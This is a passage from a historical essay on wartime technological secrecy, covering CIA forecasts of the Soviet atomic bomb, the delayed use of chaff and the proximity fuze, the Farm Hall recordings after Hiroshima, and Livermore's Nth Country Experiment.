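The predicted date also moved. A forecaster who said five years in 1945 could say five years again in 1947, making the date two years later without admitting a change of mind. Official estimates followed this pattern for a while. In October 1946 the middle of the analysts' range was about five years away. In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could have a bomb before 1953, again about five years away, and in July 1948 they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Over 20 months their central date had moved about 18 months later, and it stayed there until the Soviet test.

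### How the CIA explained its mistake

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) criticizes the agency's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. Steury was a CIA historian writing in the agency's own journal. Analysts in its Office of Reports and Estimates had so little information that they based their timetable on the American project, and in 1946 they told readers that any such forecast was "at best educated guesswork". As they continued working on the forecasts, their dates became more precise but less accurate.

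The Americans' greatest mistake was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good ore under Soviet control, and ignored evidence that the Soviets had plenty. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from its compounds. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. There was no other use for so much calcium of that purity. It was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and at that rate the Soviets could have filled their first plutonium reactor in ten weeks.

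In June 1947 the analysts worked out that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the idea because they estimated that the Soviets lacked the ore for them. Their worst-case estimate of the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was January 1950, only four months after the actual first test. By December they had dropped this estimate and were almost certain that the Soviets would not have a bomb before 1951.

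Steury takes the Bitterfeld story from the memoirs of Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked in the office at the time, and the documents behind them are not available. Lowenhaupt blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, who were mostly scientists, were not used to weighing reports from spies. He also notes that the office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them about the Soviet bomb. It was more worried about Berlin and about whether Stalin meant to start a war, and it correctly judged that he did not.

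Better intelligence did not make the American forecasts accurate. In July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Truman in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed" by slow progress in the summer of 1947. This was probably true, since Kurchatov was about to miss his first target date, but it gave the CIA no reason to shorten its forecast. A year later Arneson described the joint estimate of 1 July 1949 as the first to rest on reliable intelligence rather than "educated guesses". The new intelligence proved that the Soviets were making heavy water, which can replace graphite in a reactor, on a large scale. According to the estimate, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they used only heavy water. Arneson added that there were not even rumours of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor,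 although the Soviets' graphite reactor had been running for a year.

The analysts had also found what they thought, correctly, was a plutonium extraction plant. Arneson acknowledged that the Soviets might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war, and this gave him a reason to discount the best evidence he had.

### After the test

On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the CIA repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. On 9 September Hillenkoetter sent Truman a report of unusual radioactivity over the North Pacific. Atomic Archive's *Report of Surveilance* shows that he listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes, followed by a volcano, gases from Hanford and an accident at a Soviet plant. According to Burr, CIA analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the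 most probable date on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

Officials then measured the forecasting error from whichever date suited them. The New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Atomic Explosion Will Influence Defence Plans In United States* reported that General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the test came several months before the Chiefs' earliest estimate. On 17 October Hillenkoetter told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that his agency had made an error of "a few months" and had not been surprised. He was counting from mid-1950, which his analysts had called only remotely possible. The committee's chairman, Brian McMahon, read out the other date, mid-1953, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

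The scientists who had predicted a short monopoly were no happier about the Soviet test. "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right," the chemist Harold Urey said in Time's *Striking Twelve*. The Federation of American Scientists' *USSR and the Bomb* observed that in the first days nearly everyone, the Federation included, took the news as proof of what they had already believed.

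At the October hearing, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have found the best method without outside help. Hillenkoetter credited the skill of Soviet scientists. British police arrested Fuchs a few months later, but in July 1950 the CIA's analysts still held that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from its spies in the Manhattan Project.

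## Chaff and the proximity fuze, held back for fear of copying

A government that expects its enemy to copy a device can keep it secret, but then it gets no use from its lead. Britain held back chaff, strips of foil that fill a radar screen with false echoes, for well over a year after it worked. Britain and the United States kept the proximity fuze, a small radio device that sets off a shell near its target, out of the land war in Europe for almost two years. The dispute over flying H2S above Germany was similar, but chaff is a better test because Bomber Command's loss rates show what the secret was worth.

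### How foil strips blind a radar

A metal strip half as long as a radio wave works as a tuned aerial. The wave drives a current along the strip, which then sends out a wave that the radar picks up as an echo. The German Würzburg radar aimed anti-aircraft guns and searchlights, and a larger version guided night fighters. Its wavelength was 53.6 cm, so the best strip was about 27 cm long. A tumbling strip of this length has an average apparent size to radar of about 0.15 times the wavelength squared, or 0.04 square metres. A couple of thousand strips therefore return roughly as strong an echo as a heavy bomber. The British made them from paper with foil on one side and packed them in bundles of about a pound.

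The foil drifts with the wind while a bomber flies at hundreds of miles an hour, so a radar operator could in principle tell them apart. In *The Hinge of Fate*, part of his war memoirs, Churchill explains that this would be very hard in the few minutes available.

Churchill credits the idea to his scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, and says he put it to a committee on air defence in 1937. The committee's experts were doubtful, and nobody tested it for about four years. Joan Curran, a physicist at Britain's main radar laboratory, then cut up copper foil and strung the pieces into ladders. She recalled that in the first trial they deflected the whole baseline of the radar display, according to IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2020). Larger trials followed early in 1942. *Window and the RAF* (2011), a post on the personal blog The History Man at Large, dates the finished system, code-named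 "Window" by the British, to the same months.

### The argument over using it

Bomber Command wanted to drop the foil at once to save its aircraft. Fighter Command wanted to keep it secret until there was a countermeasure, because the Germans could work out the idea as soon as they picked up a handful of strips. The History Man at Large names Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, as the chief advocate and Sholto Douglas of Fighter Command as the chief opponent, and says the War Cabinet sided against use. Lindemann had pushed for the trials, but he too warned that the Luftwaffe could copy the foil and start a new Blitz. That was a reasonable fear in the spring of 1942, when German bombers were raiding English cathedral cities and British night fighters relied on radar to find them.

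The case for using foil grew stronger over the next year. A British raid on the French coast in February 1942 had brought back parts of a Würzburg. On the night of 3 December, a Wellington bomber with a specially trained crew flew near Frankfurt as bait, so that its wireless operator could record the radar of whatever fighter attacked it. A Junkers 88 wounded four of the crew, but the operator sent his readings home and the pilot ditched off the Kent coast. The readings showed that the German airborne radar, Lichtenstein, worked in the same frequency range as the Würzburg, according to *The Bomber War*, the Canadian official history. Strips of one length would therefore confuse the radar used by the guns, the ground controllers and the fighters.

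Bomber Command was also losing more aircraft. Between March and July 1943 it flew 14,177 sorties against the Ruhr and the Rhineland and lost 673 aircraft, or 4.7%. In June the rate on major raids reached 5.4%.

On 22 June 1943 Churchill met the heads of both commands, whose experts expected foil to cut bomber losses by more than a third. Those present assumed that the Germans must already have thought of it. They judged that Britain would have "the balance of advantage" even if the Germans copied it, because the German bomber force was declining and the attack on Germany was growing. Churchill agreed to its use as soon as German imitation could no longer harm the invasion of Sicily, which began on 10 July. He also gave the highest priority to counter-measures at home, where British fighters were getting centimetric radar, which takes far more foil to jam. History Learning Site dates the War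 Cabinet's consent to 15 July, and the bombers used foil on 24 July.

The decision depended on estimates of how soon the enemy could copy the device and which side would suffer more once both had it. The first was easy to estimate for foil, because any country that could make coated paper could copy it in weeks. If both sides use foil, each saves bombers roughly in proportion to the number it sends, so the side that bombs more gains more. Churchill admitted that nobody could be certain how strong the German bomber force was that summer. He also thought the British public would be very discouraged if raids resumed and the defences proved worse than in 1940, an effect that counting aircraft doesn't measure.

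### Germany and Japan knew the trick

The Germans had also tested foil, which they called Düppel. *Düppel considerations*, a page from a private archive of German radar papers, summarises a wartime timetable of their work. In January 1942 a conference of professors discussed how to counter foil. That October a section of the German Air Ministry called for immediate action, and in December the physicist Hans Plendl received orders to start work on techniques.

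Churchill writes that Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, had all papers on foil impounded and forbade anyone to mention it because he saw the danger to Germany's own defences. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* gives the same reason for the German restraint. The ban cannot have been total, since the timetable shows engineers working on counter-measures through the winter of 1942–43, but it may well have slowed their work.

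For more than a year, Britain and Germany both held back chaff because each feared it would suffer more if the other copied it. They cannot both have been right, at least if one counts only bombers, and by 1943 Germany clearly had more to lose. Britain's caution became harder to justify the longer the Luftwaffe stayed busy in Russia and the Mediterranean, but British planners did not know that Göring was equally worried.

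Japan developed chaff independently. A naval officer, Sudo Hajime, devised what was called *giman-shi*, or "deceiving paper", and Japanese aircraft used it with some success in night battles over the Solomon Islands in mid-1943, at about the time the British were deciding whether to use their own. A shortage of aluminium limited its use.

### Bomber losses before and after Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, dropping foil as they went. A radar station on Heligoland reported about 11,000 aircraft. That is close to the number of foil clouds that would have been in the air at once, nearly 12,000, since each crew dropped a bundle about every minute and each cloud lasted about 15 minutes. According to *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, part of the RAF's official history, the radar-controlled searchlights waved aimlessly, the guns fired badly, and one German controller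 cried out that he could not follow any of the bombers.

The RAF lost 12 aircraft that night, or 1.5% of the force, compared with 6.1% in a February raid on the same city. Over four raids on Hamburg it lost 87 of 3,095, including 30 on the last night, when crews flew through violent thunderstorms. The raids killed some 40,000 people.

The table gives losses as a share of the aircraft sent. The last four rows come from Weapons and Warfare, which reproduces an unsigned book extract. The second of these four figures appears there as 29%, clearly a misprint for 2.9%, because losses in the Hamburg raids in the same weeks were 2.8%.

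| Period | Raids counted | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Bomber Command's overall rate | 4.1% |
| March to July 1943 | Ruhr and Rhineland | 4.7% |
| 24 April to 25 July 1943 | Major raids on Germany | 4.9% |
| 24 July to 16 August 1943 | Major raids on Germany, first use of foil | 2.9% |
| 17 August to 31 December 1943 | Major raids on Germany | 4.6% |
| January to March 1944 | Major raids on Germany | 5.5% |

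With foil, losses fell by about two-fifths for a little over three weeks. Part of that drop probably came from the choice of target, since Hamburg is near the coast and the bombers spent less time over German territory than on a deep raid.

Germany first countered foil with fighters that did not carry radar. The old German system divided the approaches into boxes, and in each box a ground controller used radar to steer a fighter towards one bomber at a time. Foil made this system useless. But Hajo Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, had already been trying out single-engined fighters whose pilots hunted by eye over the target, by the light of fires, flares and searchlights. His pilots were in action by 3 July, three weeks before Hamburg. After Hamburg, the Luftwaffe switched its whole night-fighter force to this method, which it called Wild Boar. The RAF lost 58 bombers on the first raid of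 its new campaign against Berlin, in late August, and 125 of 1,669 aircraft (7.5%) in the first three Berlin raids.

A second method, Tame Boar, sent fighters into the stream of bombers on the way to the target. It came into general use around the turn of the year with a new airborne radar, SN-2, which worked on a different wavelength and was hardly affected by foil. German engineers also modified the Würzburg. One device, Würzlaus, distinguished bombers from drifting foil using the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the object reflecting it is moving. The engineers demonstrated it on 10 August, 17 days after Hamburg, and by 11 September they were demonstrating another device that detected the flicker of propellers in the echo. They could work this quickly because the test station at Werneuchen had recommended the Doppler method in January.

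Measured by bomber loss rates, the advantage lasted less than a month, though foil blinded German airborne radar for about five months. Churchill later wrote that losses fell by nearly half for some months and never again reached the earlier level. The table contradicts both claims, and on the night of 30 March 1944 Bomber Command lost 95 of 795 aircraft on a raid on Nuremberg, its worst loss of the war. But Churchill was right that the German fighter force had grown a great deal, so losses that winter might have been even higher without foil.

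Weapons and Warfare reports that some former German night-fighter men thought foil had done them more good than harm. The old box system had left most of the work to a few experienced crews, while the new tactics put the entire force into battle.

### Whether Britain waited too long

Churchill thought that Britain released foil "at about the right time", although he had made the decision himself. By a rough estimate, foil would have saved about 220 aircraft and well over a thousand men if it had cut losses by a third throughout the Ruhr campaign, as the experts hoped. But the Germans would have adapted then too. If they had adapted as fast as they actually did, Britain would have had three or four good weeks whenever it started, and those weeks were most useful when the bomber force was largest. In March 1943 Bomber Command sent 442 aircraft to Essen with about 1,000 tons of bombs, five times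 the usual load there a year earlier. The first Hamburg raid dropped about 2,400 tons. On this reasoning the delay did little harm and may have helped.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the Germans would have adapted as quickly in 1942, when they had no Wild Boar pilots and were only beginning to plan counter-measures. An earlier surprise might have lasted several months, protecting a smaller force for longer, but there is no good way to tell whether it would have saved more crews than the later one.

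The feared retaliation came on the night of 7 October 1943, some ten weeks after Hamburg, when German bombers dropped foil strips 80 cm long, about half the wavelength of Britain's older night-fighter radars. Their greatest success with foil was on 2 December 1943, when it helped them surprise a harbour full of Allied ships at the Italian port of Bari. They used it again in the raids on London early in 1944, but there were too few bombers to do much. London might have seen raids like the one on Bari if the Luftwaffe had still had its 1940 strength.

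### What the proximity fuze did

An anti-aircraft shell rarely hits an aircraft directly, so gunners tried to make it burst close by. Before the war they used a clockwork or powder fuze set to go off after a fixed time. A shell moving at 500 metres a second covers 50 metres in a tenth of a second, so a small error in the setting or the estimated range wasted the shot.

The proximity fuze is a radio transmitter and receiver in the shell's nose. It sends out a continuous wave, and an aircraft reflects some of it back. The reflected wave moves in and out of step with the transmitted one, completing one cycle for every half wavelength the shell travels towards the target. At a wavelength of 1.5 metres and a closing speed of 600 metres a second, this produces a ripple of 800 cycles a second in the fuze's circuit. The ripple grows stronger as the shell gets nearer, and at a set strength it fires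 the charge. *Radio Proximity Fuse* (1945), a Wanganui Chronicle report from the month after the war, gave the firing distance as within 70 feet.

Physicists in several countries knew how a proximity fuze could work. The hard part was building radio valves that could survive the shock of firing, some 20,000 times the force of gravity, and making them by the million. The battery also had to last in storage, so its makers kept the electrolyte in glass that broke when the gun fired, as Flight Journal describes. British researchers worked on these fuzes first, and the Tizard mission took their results to America, where a group under the physicist Merle Tuve produced one that worked in shells.

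In American naval fire in 1943, five-inch anti-aircraft shells with proximity fuzes scored about three times as many hits per shell as those with older fuzes. They made up about a quarter of the shells fired and accounted for about half of the hits. The usual estimate is higher, that the fuze made shells five to ten times as deadly as contact or time fuzes did. At the start of the Blitz, British gunners needed an estimated 20,000 shells to bring down one aircraft, so a gain of that size would have reduced the number to between 2,000 and 4,000. But comparing results before and after the fuze arrived overstates its effect, because better gun-laying radar came into use in the same years and improved the results of both kinds of shell. The naval comparison is fairer because ships fired both kinds at the same targets.

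### The rule that kept it over water

According to Allen, in an article for the Warfare History Network, General Henry Arnold and other leaders of the Army Air Forces opposed the fuze because they feared the enemy would obtain it and use it against Allied aircraft. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the British and American war effort, then banned the use of weapons with proximity fuzes anywhere the enemy might recover one. Firing them at sea carried less risk because a dud shell would sink. WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo* attributes the rule to Britain's experience with a German magnetic mine, which British experts had recovered and taken apart to find a defence.

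The fuze therefore went first to warships. The cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese aircraft with it near Guadalcanal in January 1943. Manufacturers kept the secret by dividing the work between firms that made the parts and people who assembled them, neither of whom knew how to do the other's job.

As with foil, two estimates decided the matter, but this time they favored withholding the fuze. Thousands of Allied bombers were flying over German guns, while few German aircraft were flying over Allied ones, so the Allies would have suffered more if both sides had the fuze. American air leaders wanted it held back because a German copy would have killed their crews, whereas RAF Bomber Command had wanted foil used to protect its own.

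The first big exception was the defence of England against the V-1 flying bomb in the summer of 1944. Dud shells fired from the English coast fell into the sea or on British soil, and the V-1 had no crew to report back.

The Combined Chiefs released the fuze for the land war near the end of 1944, and American artillery first used it widely in December, against the German offensive in the Ardennes. A shell fired at troops detected its echo from the ground and burst above them, so its fragments hit men in trenches whom an ordinary shell would have missed. Gunners could also produce air bursts with time fuzes, but only when an observer could see and correct them.

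### Captured and stolen fuzes

Germany never fielded a copy. It had between 30 and 50 proximity-fuze designs of its own, but none entered service, according to doc.surf's encyclopaedia entry *Proximity fuze*. Some accounts of the Ardennes fighting describe German troops overrunning stocks of the new shells without realising what they had. Even if they had realised, Germany would have had only five months to copy the fuze before the war ended. The Berlin radar took 17 months to go from a captured magnetron to the first few dozen sets. At that pace, a fuze captured in December 1944 would have led to a few German ones in the spring of 1946.

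A captured fuze would have been more dangerous as a guide to jamming than as a model to copy, because building a jammer takes much less work than building millions of fuzes. The fuze's designers had found that a suitable radio signal could defeat it. WW2DB reports that they guarded this discovery more closely than the fuze itself, because Vannevar Bush believed the American armed forces would refuse to use the weapon if they knew.

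The Soviet Union probably obtained a fuze from an American factory. Julius Rosenberg, an engineer whom the United States executed for espionage in 1953, had worked as an army inspector at Emerson Radio, which made them. At his trial his brother-in-law David Greenglass, the Los Alamos machinist, testified that Rosenberg had told him of stealing one. Decades later Alexander Feklisov, the Soviet intelligence officer who had handled Rosenberg, wrote that Rosenberg gave him a complete fuze at the end of 1944. Neither man is an ideal witness, since Greenglass later admitted giving false evidence on another point and Feklisov could have read the trial record before he wrote. But Feklisov had no need to confirm this part of the prosecution's case, and Rosenberg had the opportunity to take one. The story that Soviet engineers used the sample in the missile that brought down an American U-2 spy plane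 in 1960 is much weaker, because by then they had had more than fifteen years to develop their own fuzes.

### The delay and the lead it protected

The dates for the two devices run as follows.

| | Foil | Proximity fuze |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for use | Early 1942 | January 1943, at sea |
| Release against Germany | 24 July 1943 | December 1944, on land |
| Length of the delay | About a year and a half | About 23 months |
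| First German use of its own version | 7 October 1943 | None |
| Time before the Germans recovered | Under a month on losses, about five on airborne radar | Did not recover before the war ended |

Britain held chaff back for about a year and a half to protect a lead it did not have, since Germany was discussing the same device by January 1942. The Allies did lead in the proximity fuze until the end of the war, but secrecy was only one cause. Another was industrial capacity. More than 100 American firms helped make some 20 million fuzes, at a cost to the Navy of 800 million dollars, while German industry could not make even magnetrons in quantity.

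The rule was most useful in 1943. If the Germans had recovered a dud that January and copied it as quickly as they developed the Berlin radar, they would have had a few trial fuzes by mid-1944, when Allied bombers were still over Germany every day. By autumn 1944 a copy could no longer have arrived in time to matter, but Allied infantry went without the fuze until December.

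## Hiroshima as proof that a bomb was possible, and the Nth Country Experiment

Until a government uses a new weapon, it can hide both how to make it and the fact that it works. When the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, it showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible, though most of the Manhattan Project's methods were still secret.

### The German physicists at Farm Hall

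At the time, Britain was holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recording their conversations. They included Otto Hahn, a discoverer of fission, and Werner Heisenberg, who had directed German work on uranium. In June 1942 the German physicists had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that building a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had, and Germany gave up the attempt.

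A British officer told Hahn about Hiroshima shortly before dinner, and Hahn told the others. German History in Documents and Images publishes the conversation that followed as *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Heisenberg said, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." Hahn had not expected a bomb for another twenty years. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist, doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium. The physicists suspected a bluff to make Japan surrender, and believed the news only after the official announcement at nine o'clock. They had thought they were far ahead of the Allies, according to *Bomb Apologetics*, an article in *Physics Today*.

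Heisenberg told the others that about a year earlier, a man from the German Foreign Office had reported an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden and asked him whether this was possible. Heisenberg had answered no with complete conviction. The threat was easy to dismiss because the Americans had reason to make it whether or not they had a bomb.

Once the scientists accepted the news, they began to work out how the Allies had done it. The reports included figures for the money and workforce, and the scientists argued about which method of separating uranium would have needed so many people. Paul Harteck, a chemist, estimated that the Allies had employed a hundred times as many people as Germany. The scientists therefore learned from the announcement roughly how large the effort had to be, as well as that it had succeeded. Heisenberg wondered what Stalin was thinking that evening.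 He thought the Soviet Union also had physicists good enough to build a bomb, but Hahn considered the British and Americans far better at separating uranium.

Some of their remarks show why doubt about whether a bomb was possible had mattered so much in Germany. Erich Bagge, another of the physicists, said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on a bomb and failed, all the physicists would have had their heads cut off. Heisenberg said they would not have had the moral courage in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. After Hiroshima, a physicist in any country could ask for resources on that scale with far less risk.

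The recordings are poor evidence of why Germany failed. Within hours several of the men were saying they had never really wanted a bomb, which *Bomb Apologetics* treats as a self-serving story. Their disbelief is more credible, because they expressed it at dinner, before they had time to agree on a story, and it did them no credit as scientists.

### August 1945 in Washington and Moscow

The American government soon published much more than the fact that a bomb was possible. On 12 August it released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chairman of Princeton's physics department. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, Gordin said that Groves had the report carefully vetted so that it would contain only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out for itself within one to two years.

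Eight days after the report came out, Stalin's government set up the Special Committee under Beria. Gordin counts three Soviet starts on a bomb, in 1940, 1943 and 1945, and considers only the last one serious.

The Soviets translated the Smyth Report and distributed it widely. Gordin thinks that published sources, including newspapers and testimony to Congress, gave them most of what they needed to know about how many plants to build and the order in which the processes ran. Careful readers could also learn from what the Americans had left out.

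The Soviet project could use the report more freely than its stolen papers. Spies had collected about 1,000 pages of useful material from the Manhattan Project, but Beria let only the heads of the large laboratories and their deputies read it, and they had to sign a promise not to pass it on. The papers also came without scales, so nobody could tell from them how big the factories had to be. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible but not that any particular stolen paper was genuine, so Beria kept having the material checked, partly by laboratories he set up to repeat one another's work.

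Gordin did not estimate how much time the Smyth Report saved. Under the standard used to vet it, a rival might save as much as a year or two on any one problem, a large loss in a monopoly that lasted four years. It probably seemed a smaller loss to Groves, who was soon telling Congress that the Soviets might need twenty years to build a bomb.

### Norbert Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, thought that Hiroshima had given away more than any document could. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he treated scientific research as a kind of codebreaking. He explained that a codebreaker most needs to know that a message is not gibberish, which is why people who send secret messages sometimes mix in meaningless ones. Likewise, he wrote, a scientist who attacks a problem that he knows to have an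 answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

Wiener concluded that the only secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb could be built. He thought good scientists and laboratories were so widespread that, once people knew a bomb was possible, they could work out how to build one anywhere in the world in "merely a few years".

He gave no calculation for the fifty per cent, but the dates allow a rough check. The United States took about two years and five months after Einstein's letter to begin the full-scale effort, which Gordin dates from the beginning of 1942, and another three and a half years to test a bomb. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union took two weeks to make the bomb its first priority and four years to test one. If proof that a bomb was possible had removed the Americans' initial delay without shortening the building time, it would have saved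 them about 40% of their six years.

That is probably too high, because American scientists spent part of the early period on research that any country would have had to do. Soviet scientists had also done some of this research before Hiroshima. As far as the dates show, knowing that the work would succeed did not speed up the later stages. The Soviet Union took about as long to get from its first reactor to its first test as the United States, which did not have that assurance. Gordin says the American project treated the possibility of a bomb as an open question until about 1943.

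"A few years" was about right for the Soviet Union, but Britain needed seven and France more than fourteen, even though both had good scientists. Wiener treated the problem as an intellectual one, but knowing that an answer exists does not help much with mining ore or running a reactor.

Wiener also argued that secrecy slowed the side that practised it. During the war, three American military projects needed to solve the same kind of equation, which Wiener had worked on himself. They were at different levels of secrecy and could not share the solution, so each had to find it separately. He estimated the delay at six months to a year, and probably a good deal more. He thought an enemy who stole the solution would have had to make very good use of it to do as much harm.

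### What the spies had already told Moscow

Soviet physicists learned much less from Hiroshima than the Germans at Farm Hall did. Kurchatov had the spies' reports and was already convinced that a bomb could be built. On this view, the main effect of Hiroshima on the Soviet bomb project was to raise its priority.

The growth of the Soviet project supports that objection. The project was still small in May 1945, when Beria and Kurchatov already knew what the spies had reported, but by the end of August it had first priority for resources across the whole economy. The stolen information could not have improved nearly enough in three months to explain that change.

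But the change in priority partly reflected a change in what Stalin and Beria believed. They had suspected that the early intelligence was a trick, much as Heisenberg had dismissed the threat to Dresden, but nobody could fake the destruction of a city. Proof that a bomb was possible may therefore have mattered more to the politicians funding the work than to the scientists.

Stalin had other reasons to act in August 1945. The war with Germany had ended in May, which freed people and materials. The United States had also shown that it had the bomb and would use it on a country that could not retaliate with one. Soviet physicists later said that this was why they had wanted a bomb. The effect of fear cannot be separated from the effect of proof, because Hiroshima gave Stalin both on the same day.

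The British case suggests that a government that knows a bomb is possible will not hurry much to build one unless it is also afraid. British scientists had known that a bomb was possible for longer than anyone, and some had helped to build the American one. Yet their government, which had an American ally and little money, took 17 months after Hiroshima to decide to make its own.

Gordin told the Carnegie Council that the Soviets would probably not have needed much longer to build a bomb without spies. If so, stolen designs were not essential, and a country could design a working bomb from public knowledge alone. An American laboratory tested this in the 1960s.

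### The Nth Country Experiment

France became the fourth country to test a nuclear bomb in early 1960. American analysts, who had spent years asking which country would be fourth, then began to write about the "Nth country", meaning any of an unknown number that might follow. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began its Nth Country Experiment in spring 1964, some months before China's first test.

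The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that has obtained and published most of the declassified papers, reports that they do not show who wanted the experiment or why. According to the papers, the laboratory asked a few physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one with a "militarily significant" yield. A few of these weapons were supposed to significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

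Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and had come to the laboratory for a year. Robert Selden joined them in the spring of 1965. Dobson had studied the magnetism of atomic nuclei, Pipkorn had studied solids, and Selden had studied liquid helium.

James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore, introduced their later briefings to officials. The transcript, in Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, sets out the rules:

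- The physicists could use only unclassified literature.
- They could ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments, but the staff could use only published information and techniques.
- They worked apart from the rest of the laboratory and could communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing.
- The committee and the staff would not volunteer any information.

Frank explained that the committee insisted on communicating in writing because a raised eyebrow can give away a secret. He compared the committee to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether the road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving in the wrong direction. The physicists also needed security clearances, because American law made their own ideas secret as soon as they had them.

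The laboratory expected the experiment to take one year. The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, more than two and a half years after they started, and the laboratory "tested" it on paper in April 1967. "It was incredible how we kept underestimating the time," Selden told the officials. Dobson and Pipkorn worked only half time on the design at first, so the total effort came to about three man-years. Almost half of that went into the final report and other documents.

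The physicists might have finished even sooner if they had been in a hurry. They chose a problem partly because it was challenging and appealed to them. Two reviewers at Livermore, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

### The verdict on the design

*No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is the source of the popular version of the story, in which three young physicists with no nuclear knowledge showed that they could design a working bomb. The people who judged the design at the time did not all agree. The table lists their judgements in order.

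| Date | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| By March 1967 | The experimenters | The design was credible without a test |
| By March 1967 | Eby and Germain | Confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted |
| April 1967 | The oversight committee | Gave a party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club" |
| December, probably 1967 | A State Department notice | The physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design" |
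| Summer 1968 | Frank, introducing a briefing | The experiment was a success |
| After the last briefing, as Dobson recalled in 2003 | Frank | The bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima |

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thought it misleading to cite the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design. He pointed out that the censors had removed every passage that could settle whether the design would have worked, and that the surviving fragments of the reviewers' critique were all sceptical. The laboratory's calculations disagreed with the experimenters' figures. He also argued that American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because of thousands of test explosions, which the three physicists did not have. He suspected the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most, though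 he called this a hunch.

At that time the only positive evidence outside the experimenters' own claims was Dobson's memory of what Frank had said. In January 2025 the National Security Archive released a transcript of the briefings that includes both the party and Frank's statement. While listing what the briefers could say in public, Frank told the audience that the fact that the experiment had succeeded was unclassified. The transcript makes it much more likely that Livermore judged the design would work.

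They do not give a yield, and Frank had reason to present his laboratory's project well. They also cast a little doubt on Dobson's memory. He recalled that he learned only after the last briefing whether the design would have worked, but according to the transcript, the laboratory gave the physicists their test results in April 1967. Both accounts could be true if those first results were incomplete.

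### Who could have done it

The physicists said they had two advantages over the much larger and more distinguished staff of wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read what scientists had published since 1945. In an interview decades later, Dobson mentioned only the first. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), he said the big advantage over men like Fermi "was that we knew it could work".

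This agrees with Wiener, but the experiment cannot show how much it helped to know that a bomb was possible. That would take a second group working from the same literature without knowing it, and by 1964 every physicist knew. The physicists in the experiment also had Livermore's computers.

One official asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same. Frank thought they could not. Livermore was selective in hiring physicists, and even more so in choosing recent graduates for research posts, because it wanted people who had shown they could work independently. He placed all three participants in the top quarter of Americans with a doctorate in physics. A large country would have plenty of physicists that good, but a small one might have few, and it would have other uses for them.

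Frank also doubted that documents were worth as much as people supposed. He recalled that after the war many people believed the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought most technical people would consider understanding much harder to hand over than papers, and at least as important to a design project. The Soviet experience fits this view, since Kurchatov's staff had to repeat work that Fuchs had already described. Sociologists who study know-how make a similar argument.

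Wiener took nearly the opposite view. He called the idea that only Americans had know-how a "touching belief". He thought the Manhattan Project had succeeded because fear of the Nazis had brought together scientists from many countries.

The experiment gives each of them some support. Three able people learned enough from books, without anyone having to teach them, to produce a design that impressed the professionals. But they needed nearly three years, and they learned only what a person can learn at a desk. They never had to machine a part or find out why a batch of material was bad.

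### What the experiment left out

Frank acknowledged that the experiment ignored political obstacles, such as treaties, and excluded engineering and fabrication. It also left out the production of nuclear material, which he called the first major technical problem in making a bomb.

C. R. Henry estimated some of these missing costs in an appendix to Livermore's summary of the experiment. He concluded that plutonium would be the major expense for a country that wanted to make five to ten weapons a year. A typical estimate for the plutonium plant was 60 million dollars. Running it would cost about 10 million a year and take several hundred workers. With 300 workers, the plant would use as much labour in four days as the three physicists had put into their whole project.

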